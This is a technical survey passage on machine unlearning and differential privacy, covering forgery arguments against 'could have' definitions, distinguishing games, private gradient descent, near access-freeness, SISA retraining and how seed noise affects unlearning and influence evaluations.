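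Thudi and colleagues prove that such twins exist under certain conditions. The average gradient of a large batch is usually close to the population average. As batches grow, two datasets from the same population therefore give increasingly similar steps, and for any tolerance above zero, the probability that one dataset can reproduce every training history of the other approaches 1, provided the number and length of the histories stay fixed. The proof needs some tolerance, but so does any real check, because rounding differs between computers.

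The same reasoning applies to training logs. A developer might offer a log of every batch and every intermediate set of weights as evidence of retraining, but a plausible log that omits the record doesn't prove that the developer trained that way. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for procedures, so outsiders need some way to audit a developer's claim to have run a certain procedure.

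This argument defeats any definition that requires only that retraining could have produced the model. Cao and Yang's looser standard is one example, since it accepts a match with any possible retrained system. Neel and colleagues attribute a similar criterion to SISA, a method that trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only the affected ones. SISA does retrain without the deleted record, so the weakness is in the criterion, not the method.

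Definitions stated over distributions hold up better. Thudi and colleagues extend their conclusion to a "distribution of models", but they do so by changing how often training on the second dataset draws each sequence of batches, so that its weights follow the same distribution as weights from the first. This sampling rule is part of A. Once the specification fixes it, for example as a uniformly random shuffle, A(D∖S) is a single distribution that models from A(D) generally don't follow. The (ε, δ) definition is also about two procedures, A and M. Thudi and colleagues accept that methods with proven bounds of this kind give rigorous guarantees, but add that someone must verify that the developer used the method.

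Their argument limits what anyone can prove from one model, but a model can still be strong evidence. In the toy model, retraining without the 22 could produce an output of 10 by chance, but the original training is about 3,000 times as likely to produce it. If the 6 is left out instead, the original training is only about 2.4 times as likely as retraining to produce a 10.

Kurmanji and colleagues report the criticism that matching a particular retrained model is not necessary either. Retraining with other hyperparameters could give a different distribution, and a good removal method might match that one instead. A specification can answer this objection by fixing the hyperparameters, as the publisher's column does, or by accepting a match with any of several listed procedures.

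### How rare the coincidences are

Dixit and colleagues reply to Thudi and colleagues by measuring how much of the space of possible data could replace a given record. They call a data point a forgery if its gradient is within a distance ε of the original record's gradient. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the definition of unlearning.) For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of the set of forgeries shrinks in proportion to ε, or to ε^d once ε is small enough, where d is the number of dimensions of the data.

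For a wider class of models, Dixit and colleagues prove that the volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where r is roughly the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on the gradient. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times smaller reduces this bound by a factor of ten billion. They prove similar bounds for batches and show that a random draw from an ordinary data distribution is extremely unlikely to be a forgery. A dishonest developer would therefore need unusual data, which they suggest an auditor could find with statistical tests.

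They cite two earlier replies that support the same conclusion. Baluta and colleagues found exact forgery unrealistic because small rounding errors grow during training. Suliman and colleagues found that forged batches usually cause larger errors than the harmless randomness of computing does.

These results suggest that forgery is difficult, but they don't show that twins are absent. There are about 10^139 ways to choose a batch of 100 from 1,000 examples. If each batch had a 10^−100 chance of matching a given gradient, about 10^39 batches would still match on average, even if nobody could find one. The bounds also assume that data vary smoothly, but real collections contain exact copies. A copy is a perfect forgery, though a fairly harmless one, because a reference model that keeps the copy would differ little from the original model.

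The reply therefore does not refute the logical point about "could have" definitions, but it does change what to expect in practice. An honest retraining will almost never reproduce the original weights, and a false log may leave detectable signs.

### A distinguishing game

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning the way cryptographers often define security, as a game that no realistic opponent can win. The opponent knows the training and unlearning methods and chooses the dataset. A challenger trains a model on it and gives the model to the opponent, who then chooses the forget set. The challenger unlearns that set from the original model, retrains a second model without it, and presents the two results in random order. The opponent must guess which model was retrained.

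A method achieves "computational unlearning" if no opponent with realistic computing power can tell the unlearned model from the reference model noticeably better than chance. The opponent sees both models' weights in the white-box version and can only query the models in the black-box version.

Some simple methods pass, such as deleting an example from a nearest-neighbor classifier. The classifier stores its training examples and labels a new input by the most similar ones, so the deletion gives exactly the classifier that retraining would give. Passing is harder for neural networks. Brimhall and colleagues prove that if training is random, a deterministic unlearning method always fails, because the opponent can run the method on the original model and check which of the two candidates matches the result. If training is not random, the method must reproduce the retrained model exactly.

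The toy model shows how much stricter this is than the (ε, δ) definition. Suppose a developer removes the 6 by adding 1.33 to the trained output. An output of 9.5 becomes 10.83, which is exactly what the same run would have given without the 6. Over seeds, the modified outputs follow the same distribution as retrained ones, so the method satisfies the earlier definition with ε = δ = 0. But it loses the game almost every time, because the opponent knows the original output and can predict the modified one by also adding 1.33. A method can therefore lose even if it answers the single-run question perfectly, so losing doesn't imply that any trace of the 6 remains.

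Brimhall and colleagues also prove a limit on adding noise to a model's answers, a technique from differential privacy. If the developer leaves the model itself unchanged and relies entirely on this noise to pass the black-box game, the noise must hide the effect of any forget set, including the whole dataset. The model is then about as useful as an untrained one. The proof does not cover noise added during training.

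They also played the game with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They tested three methods without formal guarantees, including selective synaptic dampening, and a fourth designed to satisfy an (ε, δ) bound. The opponents used two scores. One came from membership inference, a test that predicts from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. The other measured how far a candidate's outputs on the forget set had moved from the original model's.

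With random forget sets, the opponents guessed correctly more than 60% of the time at every size tested, and more often as the sets grew. When the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 images, they were always right. Against the fourth method, with forget sets of 1,000 images, the second score was enough to identify the retrained model every time at all five noise levels tested.

The two scores support different conclusions. The methods without guarantees mostly pushed the membership score below that of a retrained model. This is a genuine mismatch with the reference, and Kurmanji and colleagues warn that this kind of excess can expose a deleted record. The second score works because modified models stay closer to the original than retrained ones do. Any method that starts from the original weights is likely to have this property, even if it removes the data's effect completely. An (ε, δ)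 bound doesn't rule this out, because it compares only the modified and retrained models.

Whether a specification should require success in this game depends on who might have the original model. A developer that has published its weights must assume that anyone could have a copy. The insurance company has only answered queries, so an outsider could have saved some old replies but not the model. Brimhall and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently tight (ε, δ) bound may be enough when the opponent doesn't have the original model.

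## Differential privacy: limiting the difference in advance

Differential privacy applies the same kind of (ε, δ) bound to training, before anyone asks for a deletion. If one record can barely change the model, little of its influence has to be removed later.

In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork explains why the bound compares training with and without a record. An older goal was for a database to reveal nothing about a person that outsiders couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved that this is impossible in general, and that even people outside the database can lose privacy. For example, a study finding that insurance claims for hail damage to a roof usually settle for about $8,000 reveals something about claimants whose files it never used. Dwork therefore proposed limiting the extra risk to a person from being in the data.

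A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set T of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ T] + δ.

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), two datasets differ in one record if one contains it and the other doesn't. Either dataset can be D, so the bound holds in both directions. When the forget set is a single record, the resulting two inequalities are those in the definition of unlearning, applied to a removal method that does nothing. An insurance company that trained its model this way could leave it unchanged after the first erasure request and still satisfy that definition, though a regulator might not accept this.

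The toy model is noisy but not differentially private, because the definition must hold for every dataset, including one with 4,000 in place of the 22. Removing the 4,000 would shift the output by about 1,000, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 cannot hide that. A private procedure must therefore limit how much any record can contribute.

### Private gradient descent

A developer could train normally and add noise to the finished weights. But nobody has a tight general bound on how far one record can move those weights, and Abadi and colleagues argue that enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. They limit each record's effect during training instead. Each step of their method works as follows:

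1. Draw a random sample of the training data, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient of each sampled example separately.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected sample size.
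5. Move the weights in the direction opposite to this noisy average.

After the last step, an accounting method calculates the total privacy loss.

Suppose the toy model learns its mean by gradient descent, starting from 0 and using all four numbers at every step. The gradient for each number is the current output minus that number, so the first gradients are −4, −6, −8 and −22. Removing the number 22 changes their sum by 22. Clipping with C = 5 changes the gradients to −4, −5, −5 and −5. Removing one record from any dataset then changes the sum by at most 5, so the developer can work out how much noise is needed.

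Clipping also changes what the model learns, even without noise. Training with the 22 now settles at 7.67 instead of 10, because clipping limits the 22's pull to 5. Training without the 22 still settles at 6. Clipping therefore reduces the 22's influence from 4 to 1.67, but the model trained with it no longer outputs the mean.

A record can affect many steps, so its privacy losses add up. Random sampling helps, since most steps don't use the record. Abadi and colleagues also found a tighter way to add up the losses. For 10,000 steps that each sample 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10^−5, their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier method gave 9.34. Ignoring the tiny δ, someone guessing whether a model's training included the record could be right at most 78% of the time under the new bound, compared with 99.99% under the old one. A reported ε is only an upper bound, so a better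 proof can lower it without any change to the training.

The guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the model, provided they don't go back to the data. Gaboardi's *Differential Privacy* calls this resilience to post-processing and lists it among the guarantee's basic properties. The guarantee also covers text the model writes. If the developer in the textbook example had trained the earlier model privately, the same limit would apply to how much its practice questions depended on any one record.

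### The guarantee as a test

Suppose someone examines a model to decide whether its training data included the claimant's file. Any test they use flags some set of models as trained on the file. If T is that set, the definition limits the test: if it wrongly flags a share α of models trained without the file, it can flag at most a share e^ε · α + δ of those trained with it. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) credits this reading of the definition to Wasserman and Zhou and to Kairouz and colleagues.

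With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test that wrongly flags 5% of models trained without the file can flag at most 2.718 × 5%, or about 13.6%, of those trained with it. A test that flagged 5% of models at random would flag about 5% of each group. The limit applies even if the tester knows the training code and every other record.

A second limit, which is tighter for tests that flag many models, requires α plus e^ε times the share of missed models to be at least 1 − δ. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags half of the models trained without the file can therefore flag at most 81.6% of those trained with it. *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample* (2026) gives both limits.

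At ε = 8, a test with a 5% false alarm rate could in principle flag 99.97% of the models trained with the file, so the guarantee rules out very little. The actual risk may be much lower. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that some private methods allow less powerful tests than their ε implies. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) instead describes a method by its whole curve of false alarms against misses. For instance, if a record shifts a normally distributed output by a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, the best test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the record only 8.2% of the time.

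### One person and a whole topic

The guarantee weakens when several records change together. Suppose ten of the claimant's letters are separate records. At ε = 1, removing one letter can change a probability by a factor of up to e, so removing all ten can change it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. This property is called group privacy. A test that wrongly flags one model in a million could then flag 2.2% of the models trained with the letters. δ also grows, by a factor of up to about 12,800. To keep the factor for all ten letters at e, the developer would need ε = 0.1 for each.

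A person's protection therefore depends on what counts as a record. If all of the claimant's letters form one record and the developer clips their combined gradient, ε = 1 covers them together. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, warn that developers must choose this unit carefully and may need one record per user. If the textbook fills 300 records, the combined factor at ε = 1 is e^300, which is too large to be a useful limit.

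Differential privacy guarantees even less for a whole topic, since a topic like organic chemistry may appear in hundreds of thousands of records. This is deliberate, because a private model is supposed to learn what many records have in common. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) cautions that differential privacy protects individual contributions and doesn't address content safety. A developer who wants a model without chemistry needs concept removal.

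However, an empty bound doesn't show that the model has learned the topic. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. Models wrote encyclopedia articles from titles, and another model checked each claim against the real article. On articles about recent AI systems, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 27.7% for GPT-2 XL, which is older than most of those systems. On recent science articles, both models scored about 39%. Private training therefore may or may not keep a model from learning a topic.

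### Cause and correlation

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes a promise to people that letting a study use their data will not affect them. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) makes this causal claim precise. Its example is a survey about a genetic disease, in which Ada and her son Byron both take part. Ada's genes affect her own answer and, through inheritance, Byron's.

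If someone changes only Ada's entry in the database, differential privacy limits the change in the probability of any survey result to a factor of e^ε, however Ada's entry is related to Byron's. If someone could instead change Ada's genes before Byron's birth, both entries might change, so the limit would rise to e^(2ε). The published result can also reveal more about Ada's health than ε suggests, because Byron's entry carries information about it.

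Some earlier papers concluded that differential privacy assumes records are unrelated. Tschantz and colleagues reply that differential privacy limits the effect of one entry, which doesn't require that assumption, and that the assumption is needed only to limit what outsiders can infer. A differentially private model may therefore still learn the claimant's settlement figure from a newspaper.

Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to build a reference model. A dataset of a million records has a million reference distributions, one for each record that might have been missing. The proof covers all of them at once because it uses only the clipping threshold, the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. None of these requires knowing what a particular record contains.

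However, the reference model is also trained by the private procedure. Differential privacy keeps the model close to what private training would have produced without the record, but the result may be far from any ordinarily trained model. In the toy example, the clipped model trained without the 6 settles at 8.5 if there is no noise, while ordinary retraining would give 11.33.

### Near access-freeness

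Private training protects against someone who holds the weights, but users of most deployed models see only the outputs. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) calls this mismatch the most consequential difficulty with private training in its setting. Copyright raises a similar issue, because a model may learn ideas from a protected poem but should not reproduce it.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare outputs. For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

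p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

This is the strictest version of the definition. Another version limits the average logarithm of the ratio. Suppose that on some prompt the safe model would produce something substantially similar to the poem once in 10^30 attempts. With k = 10, p may do so at most about once in 10^27 attempts. If a user pastes in the whole poem and asks for a copy, the safe model will probably comply, and p may too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a word processor isn't at fault when someone pastes a poem into it.

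The bound applies in only one direction and doesn't restrict the weights, which could store every poem in the training data. It requires no added noise, but it does require a safe model for each protected work. Training a separate one for each work would take far too much compute, so Vyas and colleagues split the data into two halves, with each work in only one, and train a model on each half. For any work, one of the two models was not trained on it and can serve as safe_C.

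The method then combines the two models by giving each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two probabilities the models assign it. Suppose each model recites a poem from its own half of the data 50% of the time and otherwise writes the same kind of new text. Neither model can recite the other's poem, so the smaller probability is zero for both poems, and the combined model writes only new text. It does so at most twice as often as either original model, which gives k = 1. However, each model learns from only half the data, and neither is safe for a poem that appears in both halves.

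In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that near access-free models can still copy their training data verbatim. One reason is that the bound applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a safe model answers every question with a fair coin flip. A second model stores a book as a string of ones and zeros, and when a user asks for a particular digit, it gives the right one 50.35% of the time. This model satisfies the definition with k = 0.01. But if the user asks for the same digit about 200,000 times and takes the more common answer, that answer will be right 99.9% of the time. Repeating this for every digit recovers the book.

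The guarantee can also be too weak on a single prompt, because the combined model has a separate k for each prompt, and k can be very large. Suppose a prompt describes only the ideas of a poem. The first model always answers with the poem, while the second has a one in 2^1000 chance of writing it by accident. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, which is zero for everything except the poem, so after rescaling it recites the poem every time. The theorem still holds, with k = 1000, but gives no useful protection. Cohen's proof uses a training algorithm designed to store works under their ideas, so it shows that the definition permits copying, but ordinary models may behave better.

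Cohen also reviews earlier criticism. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi built an attack that reliably made a protected image model produce infringing outputs, although they tested a modified version of one of the original algorithms. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that, legally, someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would have copied it from somewhere else.

Cohen's alternative compares what a user finally produces, after any number of prompts, with what the same user would produce in an imagined "clean room", using a model trained without the protected work or anything derived from it. Training meets the definition if every user whose chance of copying in the clean room is at most β has a chance of at most κ with the real model. Differentially private training meets it when no more than one item in the training data derives from each protected work. The bound κ is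 then roughly e^ε · β times the number of protected works involved. With ε = 5, 200,000 works and a β of one in a billion, a user's chance of copying with the real model is at most about 3%. Cohen considers the result mainly theoretical, and removing every duplicate and derivative from web data is rarely practical.

Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings, and Vyas and colleagues had said that it can't rule out infringement in every case. Researchers continue to build on the definition. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) sets a single budget for how far a model's whole response to a prompt can diverge from a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text, so a long answer doesn't get a new budget for each word. Every new prompt still gets a new budget, so Cohen's objection about repeated prompts remains.

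### What private training costs

The noise in each step of private gradient descent doesn't depend on how many examples contribute to the sum. Larger batches therefore make the noise matter less, but they need more computation. McKenna and colleagues measured this tradeoff by training versions of the language model BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. When training is limited to 10^22 arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy.

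More computing power eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found almost no improvement beyond about 10^20 operations. Improving the model further requires data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10, and 10^23 operations.

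*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that was, when released, the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or word pieces. Google trained it on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences per step. That is roughly 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 usually recommended for training without privacy.

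The table shows percentage scores on three standard tests. Gemma 3 is an ordinary model of the same size, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

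VaultGemma's developers describe it as about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier, but it showed no detectable memorization. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 50, exactly or nearly. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested reproduced some passages.

This result is stronger than the formal guarantee. A document could enter VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven identical sequences, the group factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million.

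Private training also reduces factual accuracy. In the encyclopedia test, Ramesh and colleagues found that 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims on science topics were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. Their training set was tiny, which makes private training especially hard, so larger runs may do better. But the experiment shows that the noise can prevent a model from learning facts that are repeated far too often for the one-record guarantee to protect.

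Fine-tuning an existing model privately takes much less computation, and VaultGemma's developers have since worked on it. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) covers the computation it requires and presents tools for deploying and auditing privately tuned models. Results so far are modest. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on new Wikipedia articles. On the AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8.

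Better use of public data can recover some of the loss. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) reports that carefully choosing the mix of public pretraining text, instead of using equal shares, lowered perplexity on private emails by about 13% at ε = 1. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The model had only 355 million parameters, but limited memory still restricted private training to the last two layers and the output head. Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect the pretraining data, so a model can still recite a document it memorized from that data.

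## Training reference models and measuring how much they vary

A privately trained model comes with a guarantee that needs no reference model, but few models were trained privately from the start. For the rest, the surest way to learn how A(D∖S) behaves is to remove the forget set and retrain with the same procedure. This produces a genuine reference model, but it is only one draw from the distribution and takes about as much compute as the original training. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) report in *SUPREME*, a paper on software for testing unlearning methods, that even with small image classifiers, retraining dominates the total running time when there are many forget sets or seeds.

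Cheaper ways exist, but each of them changes the reference somewhat.

### Retraining only part of a model

SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, arranges the original training so that later deletions are cheap. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe it as follows:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each example in only one shard.
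2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a query, combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.

To delete an example, the developer restores the weights saved before the model trained on the slice containing it, then retrains only that model from there. If the insurance company had used 20 shards, erasing the claimant's file would mean retraining at most a twentieth of the system.

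The savings shrink as requests accumulate. Eight requests that fall at random on 20 shards affect 6.7 of them on average, and 60 requests affect 19. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy (counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five) fell by 19.45 points. Starting each shard's model from a pretrained one reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but a request to delete pretraining data would then affect every shard.

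Bourtoule and colleagues rejected differential privacy as a substitute because they wanted a deleted record to contribute nothing. SISA achieves this exactly, but its reference is a SISA system trained without the record. That reference has the same 19-point accuracy loss on ImageNet, so a model can match it perfectly and still classify poorly.

SISA also works best for small forget sets. If the textbook's 300 records were scattered at random, they would almost certainly land in all 20 shards. A developer who expected the publisher's request could put the whole book in one shard, and Bourtoule and colleagues propose a version that groups data by how likely people are to request its deletion. These groupings don't help much when the forget set is the whole subject of organic chemistry, unless someone first sorts the data by subject.

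A developer can also save computing by repeating only the last stage of training on a small model, fine-tuning a pretrained model once with the forget set and once without it. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, took about ten minutes. Because the authors are invented, the pretrained model cannot have learned anything about them, so fine-tuning without the forget set gives a true reference. The same experiment with the textbook would be misleading if the pretraining data already contained the book or many like it.

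### Models trained on random subsets

Feldman's memorization score compares models trained with and without an example, so measuring it directly takes new training runs for every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, point out that estimating the scores of n examples with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of n/σ² runs. For 50,000 images and σ = 0.1, that is about five million runs.

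Feldman and Zhang needed far fewer runs because they trained each model on a random 70% of the data. About 70% of the models have therefore trained on any given image and 30% have not, and comparing the two groups shows the image's effect. Because the same models can be reused for every image, reaching a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, regardless of the dataset's size. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models for each of two smaller datasets and 2,000 for ImageNet. Their error bound gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.035 for the smaller datasets and 0.05 for ImageNet.

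About 32% of the ImageNet examples had scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for removing a random set of the same size. As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also tried training a network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This completely failed to detect memorized examples, apparently because the earlier layers had already memorized them.

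Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the idea to text. Let U be a random subset of D, and let acc(A(U), x) be the share of words or word pieces in document x that a model trained on U predicts correctly from the preceding text. The counterfactual memorization of x is

mem(x) = E[acc(A(U), x) | x ∈ U] − E[acc(A(U), x) | x ∉ U],

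where E is the average over random subsets and seeds. For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of 2.1 million documents. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given document and 300 had not.

The highest scores went mostly to unusual text, such as tables, passages in several languages and text in capital letters. One news item in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its words with an accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models that were not. Reports of specific events came next. Articles about stock options that followed a template scored only about 0.04, because the models could learn the template from other articles that used it. All these models trained on their data 60 times over, far more than is usual for a large language model, so they probably memorized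 more.

Using random subsets changes the reference, because the comparison models also lack most of the other documents. Suppose a passage occurs twice in D and one copy is enough for a model to learn it. Removing one copy from the full dataset has no effect, so the ordinary score is zero. But if each model is trained on a random quarter of the data, a subset that lacks the first copy contains the second only a quarter of the time, so the passage keeps three quarters of the score it would have had as a single copy. With ten copies it keeps about 7.5%. Neither score measures what would happen if every copy were gone, so a publisher who wants to know that needs subsets that include or exclude all the copies together.

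Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues have since trained reference models on a larger scale. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), they pretrained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters, each on a random half of a collection of web text. They used these models to calibrate guesses about which documents another model had trained on. Going from one reference model to eight improved their measure of success by 13.3%, while going from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%.

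### An estimate from a single run

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimates memorization without training any extra models. Its method, difference-in-differences, comes from econometrics and needs saved checkpoints (copies of the weights from different points in the run), a record of when the model trained on each text, and some similar text that the model never trained on.

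In an invented example, a model gives the texts in a batch an average log-likelihood of −210 just before training on them. (Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a text, so higher is better.) Held-out texts average −200. At a later checkpoint, the batch averages −185 and the held-out texts −190, improvements of 25 and 10. The held-out improvement represents what the model would have gained from the rest of its training anyway, so the estimated memorization is 15. Comparing only the later scores would have given 5, because the batch's texts were harder to begin with.

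The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, which is nearly always true. The second is that, without that training, the model would have improved as much on the batch as it did on the held-out text. This is reasonable for batches drawn at random, but forget sets are rarely chosen that way. If the forget set is a chemistry textbook, the held-out text would also have to be about chemistry, because a model may improve faster on chemistry than on ordinary web text whether or not it trains on that textbook.

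Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorized more and for longer, while the smallest showed no measurable lasting memorization. Memorization of a batch partly faded after training on it, then leveled off after about 25,000 further steps. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorization was strongest for the most recent batches. The memorization pattern in the 410-million-parameter model also predicted the one in the largest model, which makes small models useful for planning.

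These figures describe one particular training run, whereas scores from random subsets average over seeds. An investigator of the deployed insurance model would want figures for a single run. However, Lesci and colleagues' method gives only an average for a group of texts. It also measures how well the model predicts those texts, so the investigator cannot use it to learn whether training on a claim changed the model's answers about other claims.

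### Noise in the unlearned models

The results of testing an unlearning method depend on randomness in the training that produced the original model, and often on randomness in the method itself. Developers commonly train one model and repeat only the unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues tested this practice on image classifiers by training with 75 seeds, then running each unlearning method with ten seeds on every trained model.

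With I training seeds and J unlearning seeds for each, the average result has variance

(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J).

Here σ²_train is the variance due to the training seed, and σ²_unlearn is the variance due to the unlearning seed. Raising J shrinks only the second part. One of the methods, UNSIR, damages a model's knowledge of a class and then repairs the rest. For its accuracy on the forgotten class, measured in percentage points, σ²_train averaged 38.6 and σ²_unlearn averaged 22.9. Ten unlearning runs on one trained model therefore give an average with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and unlimited runs on that model would only lower it to 6.2. One unlearning run on each of ten trained models lowers it to 2.5 points but requires nine more trainings.

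Testing with a single trained model is most misleading for methods with no randomness of their own. Lanyon and colleagues found that the published code for selective synaptic dampening averages gradients within a batch before squaring them, so the result depends on how the examples are batched. Their corrected version always gives the same result from the same starting model, so someone testing it on one trained model would see no variation. Across models trained with different seeds, its accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 21 points. They had not retuned the method's settings after the correction, which may explain part of that spread.

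The retrained baseline usually varied less than the unlearned models. In most of these tests the forget set was a whole class, which a retrained classifier almost never predicts, whatever its seed. The baseline might vary more when the forget set is a handful of ordinary images. The result still matters for the (ε, δ) definition, which compares whole distributions, so a method doesn't meet it if its results match retraining on average but are sometimes 20 points too high and sometimes 20 too low.

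Andreou and colleagues tested small random forget sets with ten seeds on a dataset of celebrity faces. Selective synaptic dampening left one type of network 55 percentage points less accurate on the forgotten images than retraining did, with a standard deviation of 38 points. Each forget set had only about 18 images, so one image changed the accuracy by more than five points. Because each seed used a new forget set, the standard deviation reflects differences between forget sets as well as differences between training runs.

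Language models show the same problem. When Lanyon and colleagues repeated the TOFU experiment with five training seeds, the scores of some unlearning methods covered nearly the whole possible range.

### How noise lowers the score of a correct prediction

Someone has to check the predictions of influence methods against real retraining. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Vary and colleagues define for a given test input as follows:

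1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each typically containing half of it.
2. Have the influence method predict the output of a model trained on each subset.
3. Train R models with different seeds on each subset, and average their outputs.
4. Compute the correlation between the ranks of the predictions and the ranks of these averages across the subsets.

The LDS is the average of this correlation over many test inputs. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order.

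Retraining noise lowers the score even when the predictions are perfect. Let λ be the variance caused by the seed divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes in the expected output. This is the noise-to-signal ratio given earlier for three models. The noise has no relation to the predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged, but it increases the variance of the outputs by a factor of 1 + λ/R. If ρ is the correlation with the expected outputs, the experimenter will on average see about

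ρ / √(1 + λ/R).

The table gives this value for a perfect predictor, with ρ = 1, using the median λ over test inputs.

| Model and data | λ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT on QNLI questions | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The formula is for ordinary correlation, and rank correlation gives slightly lower values. On CIFAR-10, a method that scores 0.5 against five-run averages would score about 0.65 without noise. Even with twenty runs per subset, a perfect predictor would score only 0.92.

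The three rows are hard to compare directly because Vary and colleagues trained the image classifiers from random starting weights but fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 from fixed pretrained models. The language models' ratios of 0.19 and 0.39 therefore exclude noise from pretraining. They aren't evidence that language models are naturally less noisy, which matters to anyone who wants to remove pretraining data.

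Vary and colleagues also show how to correct for noise with only two runs per subset. Two runs on the same subset differ only because of the seed, so half the squared difference between them estimates the noise variance. Averaging over all subsets makes this estimate more accurate. The experimenter then subtracts the noise from the variance of the outputs before calculating the correlation. This method matched the accuracy of the usual five-run score with between a fifth and half as many trainings.

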